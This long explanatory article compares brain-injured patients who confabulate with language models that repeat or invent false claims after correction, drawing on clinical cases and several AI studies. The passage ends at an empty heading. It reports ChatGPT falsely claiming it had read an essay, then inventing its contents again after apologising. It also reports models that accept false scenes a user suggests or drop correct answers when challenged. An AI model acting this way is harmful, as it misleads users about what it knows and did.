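# Why language models repeat false claims after correction, and what research on confabulating patients suggests

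## What confabulation is and what a correction can change in a language model

Confabulation means saying something false without intending to deceive. Neurologists have used the word for more than a century to describe people who, after brain damage, recount events that never happened and believe their own accounts. More recently, AI researchers have applied it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can give a false date or the title of a nonexistent book as fluently as a real one. Both patients and models can repeat a false claim after being corrected.

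In an invented example of the pattern, a user asks a chatbot when a small town's public library opened, and the chatbot answers 1911. When the user says this is wrong, the chatbot apologises and answers 1908. The user says that 1908 is also wrong and that the date on the plaque over the door is 1923. The chatbot thanks the user and confirms 1923, but a few messages later it drafts a leaflet with 1911 as the opening year.

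Real models have come close to this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. These were separate attempts with no correction in between, so they show how easily a model produces a new date, but not how it responds when a user objects.

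### The clinical condition

In *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017) define a confabulation as a false memory that a person produces without meaning to deceive. They add that patients have a strong "feeling of rightness", an immediate sense that the memory is correct, and resist when others confront them with the truth.

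Not all definitions of confabulation require that resistance. In *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, the philosopher Bernecker (2017) collected definitions from the medical literature and found that most require only that the claim be false and that the patient not intend to deceive. One, by Turnbull and colleagues, also requires that the patient hold to the belief despite clear evidence against it. Bernecker thinks resistance to evidence is necessary for delusion but not for confabulation. He also doubts that a confabulation must be false, since a patient with no access to his own biography might, when asked his age, give the right number by luck. The lucky case matters little for the study of corrections, because a true answer needs no correction. The question of resistance matters more, because if the definition requires it, a patient who gives up a false memory at the first objection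 was not confabulating.

The classic cause of confabulation is Korsakoff syndrome, a severe memory disorder that results from a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), most often in people with alcoholism. Another is a ruptured aneurysm (a bulge in the wall of a blood vessel) on the anterior communicating artery, which joins the arteries supplying the front of the brain's two halves. Head injury is a third, and encephalitis, strokes and oxygen deprivation can also cause it. How common each cause appears depends a good deal on which patients a study admits. *Forms of confabulation* (Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues, 2012) describes 29 patients with amnesia, of whom nine had an aneurysm of that artery, seven had suffered oxygen deprivation, three had Korsakoff syndrome and three had a head injury. Triviño and colleagues treated 20 confabulating patients. Ten had had strokes on the right side of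 the brain, and none had Korsakoff syndrome, because the study excluded people with a history of alcohol abuse.

Armin Schnider, a neurologist in Geneva, thinks that the location of the damage matters more than its cause. In *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, Schnider (2013) writes that every known patient who acted on false memories and had a well-defined injury had damage in the rear inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes, or in areas directly connected to that region. But confabulation in general can result from damage to any of more than 20 brain areas, according to Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015) in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*. The two claims are compatible because Schnider's concerns only one of the four kinds of confabulation he distinguishes.

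The mildest kind of confabulation is the intrusion, a false item that a patient produces when recalling material in a memory test. In the word-list test that Nahum and colleagues used, healthy people produce about one false word on average, but one of their patients produced 20.

Momentary confabulations are false statements prompted by a question or remark. StatPearls, an online medical reference, gives the example of a patient who is asked "Who was the forty-fourth president of the United States?" and offers a wrong name instead of saying "I don't know." Clinicians often test for them with questions that nobody could be expected to answer, such as what the patient did on 13 March 1985.

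Fantastic confabulations have no basis in reality or logic. One of Nahum's patients, a 34-year-old man whose brain had gone without oxygen after a cardiac arrest, talked for weeks about his missions as a spy. He maintained that a helicopter full of armed soldiers had landed in his garden at home the day before to kill him.

In behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, patients act on their false memories and are confused about where they are, what day it is or why they are in hospital. Ten of the 29 patients were in this group. Five of them repeatedly tried to leave the ward to go to work, and one woman prepared for dinner guests who were not coming. One man believed he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who both visited him regularly.

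Some of these kinds overlap. Patients who act on false memories also voice them in conversation, so behaviourally spontaneous confabulation is a special case of momentary confabulation. Intrusions occur independently. The man with 20 false words answered 17 of 20 questions about himself, his surroundings and the date correctly and did not act on false memories, while one of the ten patients who did act on them produced no false words. Much of the literature uses a simpler division between provoked confabulation, given in reply to a question, and spontaneous confabulation, which is unprompted. A chat model writes only in response to input, so provoked confabulation is the closer comparison.

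Correction often fails with these patients. Schnider (2003) describes a man in hospital in Berne who was convinced he was in Bordeaux. He admitted that the view from the window did not look like Bordeaux, but added, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!" According to StatPearls, contradicting patients may even make things worse, because they may explain the first false account with further false ones. The entry gives no figures for how often this happens. Researchers disagree about why patients hold on to their false beliefs. The main theories are that patients fill gaps in their memory, that their memories go unchecked, and that the brain fails to drop expectations.

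### How a chat model produces an answer

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to predict text. Developers set the weights in training, first adjusting them so that the model's predictions fit an enormous body of writing (pretraining), then refining them so that the model answers questions and follows instructions (post-training). Any general knowledge the model has, including any date for the library, is in the weights. The weights do not change during a conversation.

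A model's reply also depends on the context, the text that the model reads before each reply. It includes the user's messages, the model's own earlier answers, any documents or search results, and usually some standing instructions from the developer. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of documentation for the Claude models, likens the context to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the text used in training. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but software outside the model carries this memory from one reply to the next. Anthropic tells programmers that, by default, each request must contain the full conversation so far, so at the tenth message the model processes the first nine again.

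From the context and the weights the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The software picks one, usually with some element of chance, adds it to the text, and the model computes the probabilities again with that token in place. The cycle repeats until the reply is complete. In symbols, each step draws from

p(next token | weights, context).

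After the words "The library opened in", several years may each have a fair probability. If the weights don't firmly link this library to one year, the model may produce 1911 on one run and 1908 on another. No step checks whether the finished sentence is true unless the developer has added one, such as a web search.

### What a correction adds and what it leaves alone

In terms of the formula, a correction changes the context but not the weights. When the user objects to 1911, the model's next input includes both the wrong answer and the objection, while the weights that made 1911 likely stay the same. The correction's effect therefore depends on how much the added words shift the probabilities. They may shift them a great deal, since models routinely follow instructions in the context.

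Most confabulating patients have trouble retaining a correction, whereas a language model has it verbatim for as long as it stays in the context. To enter the study by Nahum and colleagues, patients had to have amnesia so severe that after a long delay they recalled at most five words of a list in one test, or at most three in another. Such a patient may have forgotten a correction within hours. When a model repeats an error two messages after being corrected, the correction is still in its context, so forgetting cannot explain the repetition.

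In longer conversations, the correction is sometimes lost. The context has a maximum size, up to a million tokens in current Claude models, and some chat programs drop the oldest messages when it fills up. Others replace earlier parts of the conversation with a summary, which Anthropic calls compaction. The summary might keep the date but omit that the user had rejected two others. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall decline as the context grows, even within the limit. A new conversation starts with a fresh context, so the model is as likely to answer 1911 as it was on the first day.

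Memory features reduce this last problem by adding more text to the context. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, loads a file of the user's general preferences at the start of every conversation. It also keeps its own notes and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them, whichever limit comes first. If a line early enough in those notes recorded that the library opened in 1923, every new conversation would begin with that line in the context, but the model's weights would be unchanged.

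Only further training changes the model's weights. A developer could add the right date to the training data for a later version, which might then produce 1923 without help from the context. That would come too late for the user with the leaflet, and a single correction would be one short text among a vast number of others.

### Five things that can happen after a correction

A model may respond to a correction in five ways, here with the library as the example:

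1. The same error again. The model repeats 1911. A wrong answer that comes back when the user asks again is a persistent error.
2. A new invention. The model drops 1911 and gives 1908, which is also false.
3. An apology followed by use of the old error. The model accepts that 1911 was wrong, perhaps confirms 1923, and later writes or reasons as if 1911 were true.
4. Abstention. The model declines to give a year or replies that it does not know.
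5. Adoption of the right answer. The model gives 1923 and keeps to it in the leaflet.

One conversation can include several of these. In the invented conversation, the model made up something new after the first correction. After the second, it apologized and then repeated the old error.

Right after the user mentions the plaque, a model that will keep using 1923 and a model that will go back to 1911 may write the same sentence. Both would count as successes in an experiment that stops at that reply. Only a later task that needs the date, such as writing the leaflet, can distinguish them.

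The content of the correction also matters. If the user writes only "that is wrong", the model has to get the right year from its weights or a search, so adopting that year is fair evidence that the model had access to it. An exception is a question with only two possible answers, where "wrong" gives away the right one. If the user supplies 1923, the model can just copy it, and a model that copies readily would presumably also have copied a wrong year from a user who had misread a plaque. Abstention is not a failure when neither the weights nor the context contain the date, and after a bare correction it may well be the best result available. A reply such as "perhaps 1908" is not abstention, because it still gives the user a new false date.

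### Conflicting uses of the word in AI research

People usually call a language model's false statements "hallucinations". The term fits poorly because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, these errors have little in common with hallucination in humans, which is a perceptual experience. Several researchers use "confabulation" instead, but they mean different things by it.

NIST, the US standards agency, uses "confabulation" most broadly. In 2024 it applied the word to any false content that a system presents with confidence, including statements that contradict what the system wrote earlier in the same context. *ReFACT* (2025), a test of whether models can spot errors in scientific text, reserves the word for fluent, plausible passages that contain a subtle mistake, such as an answer that says "your RNA" instead of "your DNA".

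Two other papers give it narrower meanings that pull in opposite directions. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, mean answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in the sense that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the chance element in picking tokens. Their example is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, to which a model gave sometimes the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one under identical instructions. To detect such cases they sample several answers, ten in their main tests, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy over the groups:

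H = −Σ p(C) log p(C),

where p(C) is the share of probability that falls to the group of answers with meaning C. Suppose, as a simple case, that one estimates these shares by counting. If ten answers about the library fall evenly on five different years, H is about 1.6 (with natural logarithms), and the method flags a likely confabulation. If all ten are 1911, H is zero and nothing looks amiss, although every answer is false. The authors are open about this. They set aside consistent errors, such as common misconceptions that a model has picked up from its training data, as a different problem with a different cause.

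Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the name for only those errors. They put a question to a model in many equivalent forms, varying the wording, the instructions and the settings that control the choice of tokens. If every answer is wrong and none expresses uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation. If at least one variant brings out the right answer, they call it a "semantic illusion", because the model had the knowledge but failed to apply it. Trying more variants can therefore change the label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers, so the disagreement can't be explained by two groups being unaware of each other's work.

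For a model that states each year without hedging, the definitions sort the same wrong answers as follows.

| Answers when the user repeats or rephrases the question | NIST | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 every time | confabulation | not confabulation | confabulation |
| A different wrong year each time | confabulation | confabulation | confabulation |
| Sometimes 1911, sometimes the correct 1923 | confabulation | confabulation | semantic illusion |

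The detection rates these papers report for "confabulations" are therefore not comparable, because they may cover largely different errors.

Clinical usage supports neither restriction. The man who planned a funeral kept returning to one fixed idea, and the man with the helicopter told a series of stories, but neurologists say that both confabulate. From here on, "confabulation" means a false statement made without intent to deceive, whether it varies or stays the same, in models as well as patients. For a model, "without intent to deceive" excludes falsehoods the system produces as a means to some end, but implies nothing about whether it believes what it writes. Where it matters that a wrong answer stays the same, it is called a persistent error.

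## Conversations in which each correction brings a new invention

In the summer of 2025, two writers published conversations in which ChatGPT discussed essays of theirs that it had apparently not read. When they objected, it apologised and then described the essays wrongly again. One account, *When The Oracle Lies*, published in the newsletter *Are You Experienced*, quotes the conversation at length. Its author, Nicholas, was using GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's general-purpose model.

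### An essay about a brother who never existed

Nicholas gave the chatbot a link to his essay "Overdrawn at the Memory Bank" and asked for an analysis. The chatbot said it had "pulled the article from Substack" and praised what he had written about a 1984 television film starring Raúl Juliá. The film exists and has the same title as the essay, but the essay never mentions it. Nicholas later worked out that his link led to an intermediate page that hid the text, so the model probably had little more than the title.

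He answered that the analysis was "100% wrong" and that he had not mentioned the film. He also asked whether the chatbot had read the piece or had guessed from the title and their earlier conversations. The chatbot apologised, agreed that it had relied on the title, and continued, "I've now read your real piece." It then described the essay as being about grief, emotional repression among men of his generation and the loss of his brother, although Nicholas has never had a brother.

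When he objected a second time, he pasted in the whole essay. This time the summary was accurate. The essay was about making apps with AI and how hollow it feels to create something without effort.

Of the five outcomes set out earlier, the reply about the brother is a new invention, and the last reply is adoption of the right answer. But the reply about the brother also repeats an earlier false claim, that the chatbot had read the essay. The chatbot made that claim at the start, withdrew it in the apology and then made it again, which is the third outcome, an apology followed by use of the old error. The best reply to either of the first two messages would have been abstention, such as saying that the link did not open.

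The chatbot's admission that it had guessed from the title is weak evidence, because Nicholas had suggested that explanation in his question. The second invention, about feeling "emotionally overdrawn" and unprocessed emotions that pile up like debt, is stronger evidence because it fits the title about as well as the film did. The correction had ruled out the film but added nothing about the essay's real subject, and the model seems to have guessed again from the title.

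Nicholas was repeating an experiment he had read about in a post he could no longer find. The post was very likely Guinzburg's *Diabolus Ex Machina* (2025), since both writers compare the experience to the television series *Black Mirror*. Guinzburg had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to mention in a letter to an agent, and she published the exchange as unedited screenshots. According to a blogger who reposted her introduction, the chatbot quoted lines she had not written. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who discussed the exchange that June in *LLMs*, thinks the model was probably not reading the links, and that reasoning models able to open them, such as OpenAI's o3, might do better. He also rejects the chatbot's description of itself as "careless and dishonest", because he thinks a language model has no intentions and so cannot lie.

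### The "False-Correction Loop"

In November 2025 Hiroko Konishi, an independent researcher, named this pattern the False-Correction Loop. Her preprint, *Structural Inducements for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describes one long dialogue with a commercial model she calls Model Z. The model claimed to have read scientific documents, and it invented page numbers, sections and DOIs (the permanent identifiers of academic papers). It repeatedly apologised, claimed to have read the document and immediately invented more details. Konishi presents the loop as previously undocumented, although Guinzburg's screenshots had been public for about five months.

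In *AI False Correction Loop*, a forum summary of the preprint, DB2 adds that the document existed only as an external PDF, that the user supplied the link "or direct excerpts", and that the cycle could continue for dozens of turns. If the inventions continued with the relevant passage in the context, this was a worse failure than GPT-4o's, which ended once the model had the text. But DB2 does not specify what the excerpts covered, and an excerpt from one page would not help the model answer a question about another.

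Konishi attributes the loop to training that rewards coherence and engagement more than accuracy. That may be right, but the study cannot establish it, because Konishi analyzed one model's outputs without examining its training or comparing it with a model trained differently.

Dialogues like these show that the pattern occurs, but not how common it is, since people publish the conversations that go wrong. It is also unclear whether the objection contributed to the second invention. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai without any correction in between, and GPT-4o might have described a second imaginary essay if Nicholas had just sent the link again. To find out, someone would have to make the same request many times, objecting to the answer in half the runs and repeating the request in the other half.

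### How often a false reference comes back

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives counts from a larger test with 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two ordinary follow-up questions that build on the conversation, so each conversation has three replies. This second model has no instruction to correct errors.

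The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims. A language model acting as judge then searches the web for the source and checks whether it exists as cited and supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. For programming, the judge assesses the whole reply, which fails if it installs, imports or calls something that does not exist. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 questions from each of the other three domains and sampled up to five claims per reply. Two postgraduates checked more than 120 claims by hand. The judge agreed with them 97% of the time on whether the reference was right and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim.

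The table gives the hallucination rates, in percent, for the two models that the researchers tested both with and without web search.

| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, with search | GPT-5.2 (thinking), no search | GPT-5.2 (thinking), with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
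| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

These rates are high partly because the test concentrates on specialised material and counts a claim as a failure if its source only partly supports it. They are not estimates of how often these models are wrong in everyday use.

Search helped the models find real sources much more than it helped them describe those sources correctly. On the research questions, it cut Opus 4.5's rate of false references from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still lacked support in the source. GPT-5.2's rate of false references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its rate of unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. With search, the usual error is a real paper with invented contents, like the real essay with the invented brother. The cause may be similar, since many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models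 could not open from the links they found.

In the three domains with citations, hallucination rates rose over the course of the conversation. In programming they fell, probably because the questions became narrower. Fan and colleagues suspect that models build on their own earlier mistakes, so they counted how many false references from the first reply came back later. GPT-5 repeated 16 of its 299 false references on research questions, or about 5%. Across the seven model configurations counted, the share ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 without thinking. Together, the seven repeated 137 of the 1,860 false references in their first replies, or about 7%.

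So most of the false references in later replies must have been new. This is expected if the model has no particular false title stored in its weights and composes a plausible one each time it gives a citation. Verbatim repetition can therefore account for only a small part of the rise in errors. Earlier mistakes may still contribute indirectly, and experiments that remove a model's earlier replies can test this.

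The low figure does not mean that the models had given up the other 283 references. Nobody had challenged those references, and GPT-5 might well have confirmed one if a user had asked. A follow-up on a new point may also call for different sources. The researchers do not report how often correct references came back, so there is no baseline for judging whether 5% is unusually low.

A smaller experiment in the same paper helps explain when models guess. The researchers asked 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some obscure but real and others invented. The models abstained more often when the item was invented. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to make a guess worthwhile, while an invented one usually leaves none. Nicholas's essay may have been a similar case, because its title led to a real film.

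### Models asked whether they are sure

*HALLUHARD* shows what happens when nobody objects. For the effect of an objection, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, studied what linguists call repair, the ways in which people sort out trouble in a conversation. They gave five models 2,511 school-style maths problems and 2,600 similar ones with no answer, such as a problem with a negative number of crayons in each row. After the first answer they tried three challenges, each in a separate copy of the conversation:

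- "Are you sure?"
- "Are you sure that [the model's answer] is correct?"
- "Shouldn't it be 36?"

The number 36 was not the right answer to any of the problems. The researchers challenged the models whether their first answer had been right or wrong, which produced 76,665 replies. For the problems without an answer, they counted a reply as correct if the model declined to give a number.

GPT-4o and Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, usually repeated their wrong answers when challenged. Depending on the challenge and the type of problem, GPT-4o did so in 72–77% of cases and Phi-4 in 75–92%. Both switched to a correct answer in only about 5–10% of cases. In the rest, which were less than a quarter of cases for GPT-4o, they gave a new wrong answer.

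Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answers more often. On solvable problems it kept 57–59% of its wrong answers, corrected 12–24% and replaced 20–29% with new wrong ones. These percentages are rough because it initially got only about 50 of these problems wrong. On the unsolvable problems, where it made far more mistakes, it corrected 34–46% of them after the two challenges that did not suggest a number.

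Suggesting 36 as the answer was the most harmful challenge. After it, Claude's correction rate on unsolvable problems fell to 13%, and it replaced 39% of its wrong answers with new wrong ones. It answered 36 on 1,127 of the 2,600 unsolvable problems, roughly 200 times as often as after the other challenges. After the same suggestion, Mistral-7B, the smallest model, replaced 79% of its wrong answers to solvable problems with new wrong ones, whereas it corrected 62% when the challenge quoted its own answer back. GPT-4o was no more likely to answer 36 after the suggestion than without it.

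A model that readily drops wrong answers may also drop right ones. A version of DeepSeek-R1 corrected 62–70% of its mistakes on solvable problems, the best result in the study, but it kept only 57% of its correct answers after a plain "Are you sure?" Since 95% of its initial answers were correct, this means it lost roughly 1,000 right answers while correcting about 80 wrong ones. The exact loss is uncertain because an appendix gives the model's accuracy after the challenges as 37%, too low to fit the other figures.

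All of this concerns maths problems, which contain the information needed to work out the answer or to see that there is none. A model cannot work out a library's opening date or the contents of a hidden essay by thinking further, because it lacks the necessary facts. The study also ends with the model's reply to the challenge, so it could not detect a model that accepts a correction and later returns to its old answer.

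Neither study includes a model released in 2026. Within the model families that Fan and colleagues tested, newer models hallucinated less. For example, without thinking or search, the average hallucination rate fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2, released four months later. These rates come from answers that nobody had challenged, so they don't show how newer models respond to correction.

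GPT-4o kept most of its wrong numbers in the maths study when asked whether it was sure, but it abandoned the film as soon as Nicholas objected. The wording may explain the difference, since "Are you sure?" leaves open that the answer is right, whereas Nicholas said outright that it was wrong. The task may also matter. A model that reworks a maths problem can easily repeat its mistake and get the same number, but in Nicholas's conversation only the title linked the model's answer to the film, and that title suited other subjects just as well.

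## Defending a false claim: the patient Henry and models asked about film scenes that do not exist

In 1987 a 61-year-old man told an interviewer that he had been married for about four months. When he mentioned his four children, he laughed and added, "Not bad for 4 months!" The interviewer asked how he had managed it, and he said that he and his wife had adopted them. The couple had in fact been married for over 30 years, and the children were their own.

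The psychologist Morris Moscovitch printed part of the interview in a 1995 book chapter, *Confabulation*, and identified the man only as HW. The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti calls him Henry in her retelling of the case, *Stranger than Fiction* (2017). Surgeons had clipped a bleeding vessel near his anterior communicating artery, and tissue across both frontal lobes then died for lack of blood. Scans showed no damage to his temporal lobes, which contain the structures that form new memories.

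### What Henry did when the interviewer pressed him

Henry's answer of four months was a primary confabulation, an honest but false answer to a plain question. His claim about adoption was a secondary confabulation, a false statement made to defend an earlier one when it is challenged. Moscovitch also uses the second term for cases where the patient notices a contradiction himself and explains it away. Henry's joke suggests that he had noticed the contradiction before the interviewer raised it.

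He also partly recognized that his account was odd. When the interviewer asked whether it all sounded strange, he laughed and said, "I think it is a little strange." But when he heard that his record showed he had been married for over 30 years, he said that this did not sound more reasonable and that he really believed it had been four months. He called 30 years with the same woman "very strange".

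Henry then said that his parents, who had died in their seventies, were about 95 and 85. He said that this was his second marriage and that the first had been two years earlier, when he was 50, although he had just given his age as 62. He also said he had divorced his first wife. When the interviewer pointed out that divorce would be difficult for a Catholic, he replied that the first marriage had been invalid.

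GPT-4o dropped the film when Nicholas objected, but Henry kept his first claim and made up something to support it. His answer is an example of one of the five possible outcomes of a correction, in which the same error is repeated with a new invention.

In Moscovitch's experience, confabulating patients either stick to a story or readily give it up to please the examiner, with equal indifference. They become stubborn mainly when they are acting on the false memory, for instance by trying to leave the hospital to go home. This supports Bernecker's view that the definition of confabulation should not include resistance to evidence.

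### How a false memory gets past the checks

Moscovitch explains confabulation as a failure of strategic retrieval, the effortful part of remembering. In the form that he, Asaf Gilboa and colleagues later gave the theory, remembering has three steps:

1. A cue calls up a memory. "Where is Paris?" does so almost automatically. "When were you in Paris last?" usually takes a search, in which people use what they know about their lives to find a better cue.
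2. The person has a feeling of rightness, or lacks one, and accepts or rejects the memory on that basis before any deliberate thought.
3. A slower, deliberate check compares the memory with the question and with other knowledge. If they do not fit, the search starts again.

The 1995 chapter has only one stage of checking, and the feeling of rightness was added later. That feeling helps explain Henry's answer. His deliberate check seems to have partly worked, because he noticed that four children and four months did not go together. If the four months still felt right to him, he would have tried to reconcile the two claims instead of giving one up, and his explanation that the children were adopted would then have passed the same weak checks.

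Moscovitch suspects that the search depends more on the outer side of the frontal lobes, and the checking more on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the bottom and middle of the frontal lobes. Schnider finds damage in an overlapping area in patients who act on false memories. Damage to the memory stores makes faulty memories more common, but Moscovitch thinks patients state them because the checking has failed. A patient who can't search at all mostly leaves questions unanswered, which is the most common error even among people who confabulate.

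To test the theory, Moscovitch gave people 12 single-word cues for events from their own lives and 12 for historical events from before they were born, and asked them to describe an event for each. Confabulating patients averaged 9.0 confabulations about their lives and 11.5 about history. Patients with amnesia who did not confabulate in daily life averaged 1.2 and 3.6, and healthy people 0 and 0.7. One confabulating patient, given the word "Queen", said that Victoria had not wanted to go to school one day, and that this was why Canada has a holiday named after her. Another described a shooting contest between David and Goliath that involved Jesus and a rifle.

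These results count against the idea that memory loss alone produces confabulation, since the amnesic patients' memories were at least as poor as those of the confabulating patients. They also count against the idea that patients only put real experiences in the wrong order, because nobody had experienced these historical events. But the groups were tiny, and the historical averages for confabulating patients come from two people.

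*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018), a review of studies of brain damage, describes an experiment in which researchers recorded sixteen events in patients' lives and later asked about them. Patients with prefrontal damage recalled slightly fewer events than healthy people and did not try to put them in order, but they described the events they did recall in as much detail as healthy people did. Patients with damage to the inner temporal lobes recalled fewer events and gave much less detail. These results roughly fit the idea that the frontal lobes manage the search for memories and the temporal lobes supply their content, although only one of the prefrontal patients had damage confined to the ventromedial area.

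Henry's answers about his own skills fit the theory too. Despite prodding and strong suggestions to the contrary, he insisted, correctly, that he could not repair a typewriter or a camera. He said he could change a tyre and explained how. Moscovitch argues that people know whether they have a skill without searching for the answer. Henry's resistance also makes it unlikely that he just agreed with whatever the interviewer implied.

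### Patients who do not fit the theory

A patient described by Delbecq-Derouesné and colleagues confabulated but did well on nearly all standard tests of frontal function. Most confabulating patients are very poor at recalling a list unaided but near normal at recognising its items, because seeing an item removes the need to search memory for it. This patient instead recalled a normal number of correct items, along with many false ones, and was poor at recognition.

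Moscovitch replies that the patient's search was intact and only the later checking had failed, though he concedes that he arrived at this explanation after seeing the results. He adds that the standard tests mainly measure the outer frontal lobes, so a patient with ventromedial damage might pass them. That is reasonable, but it weakens his evidence from a patient whose confabulation cleared as frontal functions returned. If the usual tests measure little of what the ventromedial area does, that recovery is only weak evidence for his account of checking.

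Dalla Barba described two patients who confabulated about their own lives but not about general knowledge. A general failure of checking should affect both. Moscovitch answers that the questions were not equally hard. At least 12 of the 15 personal questions involved time, which usually requires a memory search, but only three of the general knowledge questions did. He designed the historical cue words to remove this difference, and patients did confabulate about history when given them. Two patients are too few to settle the matter.

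The anatomy is uncertain as well. McCormick and colleagues note that some studies found severe amnesia after ventromedial damage, while others found hardly any impairment. Many of these patients have had a ruptured aneurysm, and the metal clip that stops the bleeding can rule out an MRI scan, so researchers often don't know exactly which tissue or connections a patient has lost.

### Protecting a picture of oneself

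None of this explains why Henry's false memories had the content they did. Some researchers have proposed that patients' wishes shape what they remember. According to *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Liverani, Manuel and colleagues, 2016), Conway and Tacchi attributed confabulation to a desire to keep a coherent sense of self. Fotopoulou and colleagues observed that confabulations tended to be more pleasant than the truth, and then proposed that motivation biases the recall of people with amnesia towards the positive. Alkathiri and colleagues found a similar bias in what confabulating patients falsely recalled and recognised.

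Personality may also matter. Gainotti studied people with dementia and found that those who had tended to deny or rationalise illness, and who had a need for prestige, were two or three times more likely to confabulate. Some of Henry's answers would fit this explanation, since he falsely said that he had recently married and that his dead parents were alive. But he also falsely said that he had a failed first marriage, a claim with no apparent benefit to him.

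Moscovitch doubts that most patients with brain injuries are defending themselves against anything, because they show little concern. Henry, for example, laughed when the interviewer exposed a contradiction. Moscovitch accepts that a need to cover gaps can produce secondary confabulations, such as the adoption, but that need does not explain why Henry said four months in the first place.

Liverani and colleagues add that patients who act on false memories mostly follow ordinary habits, such as going to business meetings, with no obvious positive slant. Two of the patients described earlier, the man arranging his family's funeral and the man who thought soldiers had come to kill him, fit the motivational theory even less. Liverani and colleagues also recorded the brain activity of 19 healthy adults during a memory task that depends on reality filtering, Schnider's name for the early brain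 process that marks a memory as not belonging to the present. The electrical sign of this process was the same for pleasant photographs as for neutral ones. This is weaker evidence against the theory, because a pleasant photograph of a landscape is very different from a memory that flatters the person who has it, and none of the participants confabulated.

Bortolotti argues that confabulation can benefit people by supporting their sense of being competent and coherent. Her position is easy to confuse with the motivational theory, but she says explicitly that people do not confabulate to gain this benefit. A false story could help Henry feel like himself even if its only cause was a failure to check it.

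### Film scenes that models had called false

Language models can also make false statements about films they can otherwise describe accurately. Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, tested this on 1,000 popular films and 1,000 novels. The idea came from a conversation in which ChatGPT described a scene with a Hitler reference in *Good Will Hunting*, which has no such scene. A leading computational linguistics conference accepted the study in 2026.

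In the main experiment, each model first wrote two true and two false statements about every film or book. In a separate conversation, it judged whether each statement was true and could answer "I don't know". A user then chatted with the model about the film and presented its two false statements as favourite scenes. Another model, Mistral Large, classified whether the tested model had accepted them. Its judgments agreed closely with human raters' judgments on 100 examples.

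A simpler experiment used only films. The user asked, "What about the scene with the Hitler reference?" and then insisted that there was an explicit one. The table gives the results for films, in percent.

| Model | Judged its own true and false statements correctly | Accepted its own false statements as a user's favourite scenes | Confirmed a Hitler reference after one or both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
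| Claude Opus 4 | 93.4 | very few | 9.2 |
| Grok 4 | 97.1 | 11.2 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5 | 98.9 | 13.3 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | 58.7 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 91.7 | 64.6 | 77.3 |

The first column leaves out "I don't know" answers. Most of the false statements that models accepted were ones they had deliberately made up and later judged false. DeepSeek, for example, had invented a failed escape in *The Shawshank Redemption*, in which the prisoner Red hides in a laundry truck. When the user named this as a favourite scene, DeepSeek called it "gut-wrenching" and added, "It haunts because it's real." The results for novels were similar, but when the user asked about 162 of the most cited scientific papers, the models kept rejecting the false statements.

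Without an independent record of each film's plot, Dutta and colleagues can't be sure that every "false" statement was false. If a model had the plot wrong when it wrote the statement, accepting it later could have been an improvement. The high accuracy in the first column suggests this was uncommon.

The researchers could check the Hitler references by searching scripts and subtitles, and found that only 11.6% of the films mention him. About 85% of GPT-5's confirmations were for films with no such reference. Claude had a low confirmation rate, but it also confirmed fewer than a third of the films that do have a reference. Some of its resistance therefore came from a general tendency to deny such scenes rather than from better knowledge of the films.

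GPT-5 rejected most of its own false scenes but accepted most of the Hitler references, possibly because an invented plot point, such as the recapture of an escaped prisoner, contradicts something the model has learned about the story, while a passing mention of Hitler does not. When pressed further, GPT-5 accepted the false claim for about 40% of the films on which it had initially resisted, while Claude Opus 4 did so for less than 2%.

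In an article republished by Stuff, the head of the research group writes that a model may stand by a false reply when a user challenges it with facts, and presents this as the group's finding. The experiments did not test that, because the user always pushed towards the falsehood and never corrected it. They show how readily models adopt and embellish an answer the user supplies.

### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

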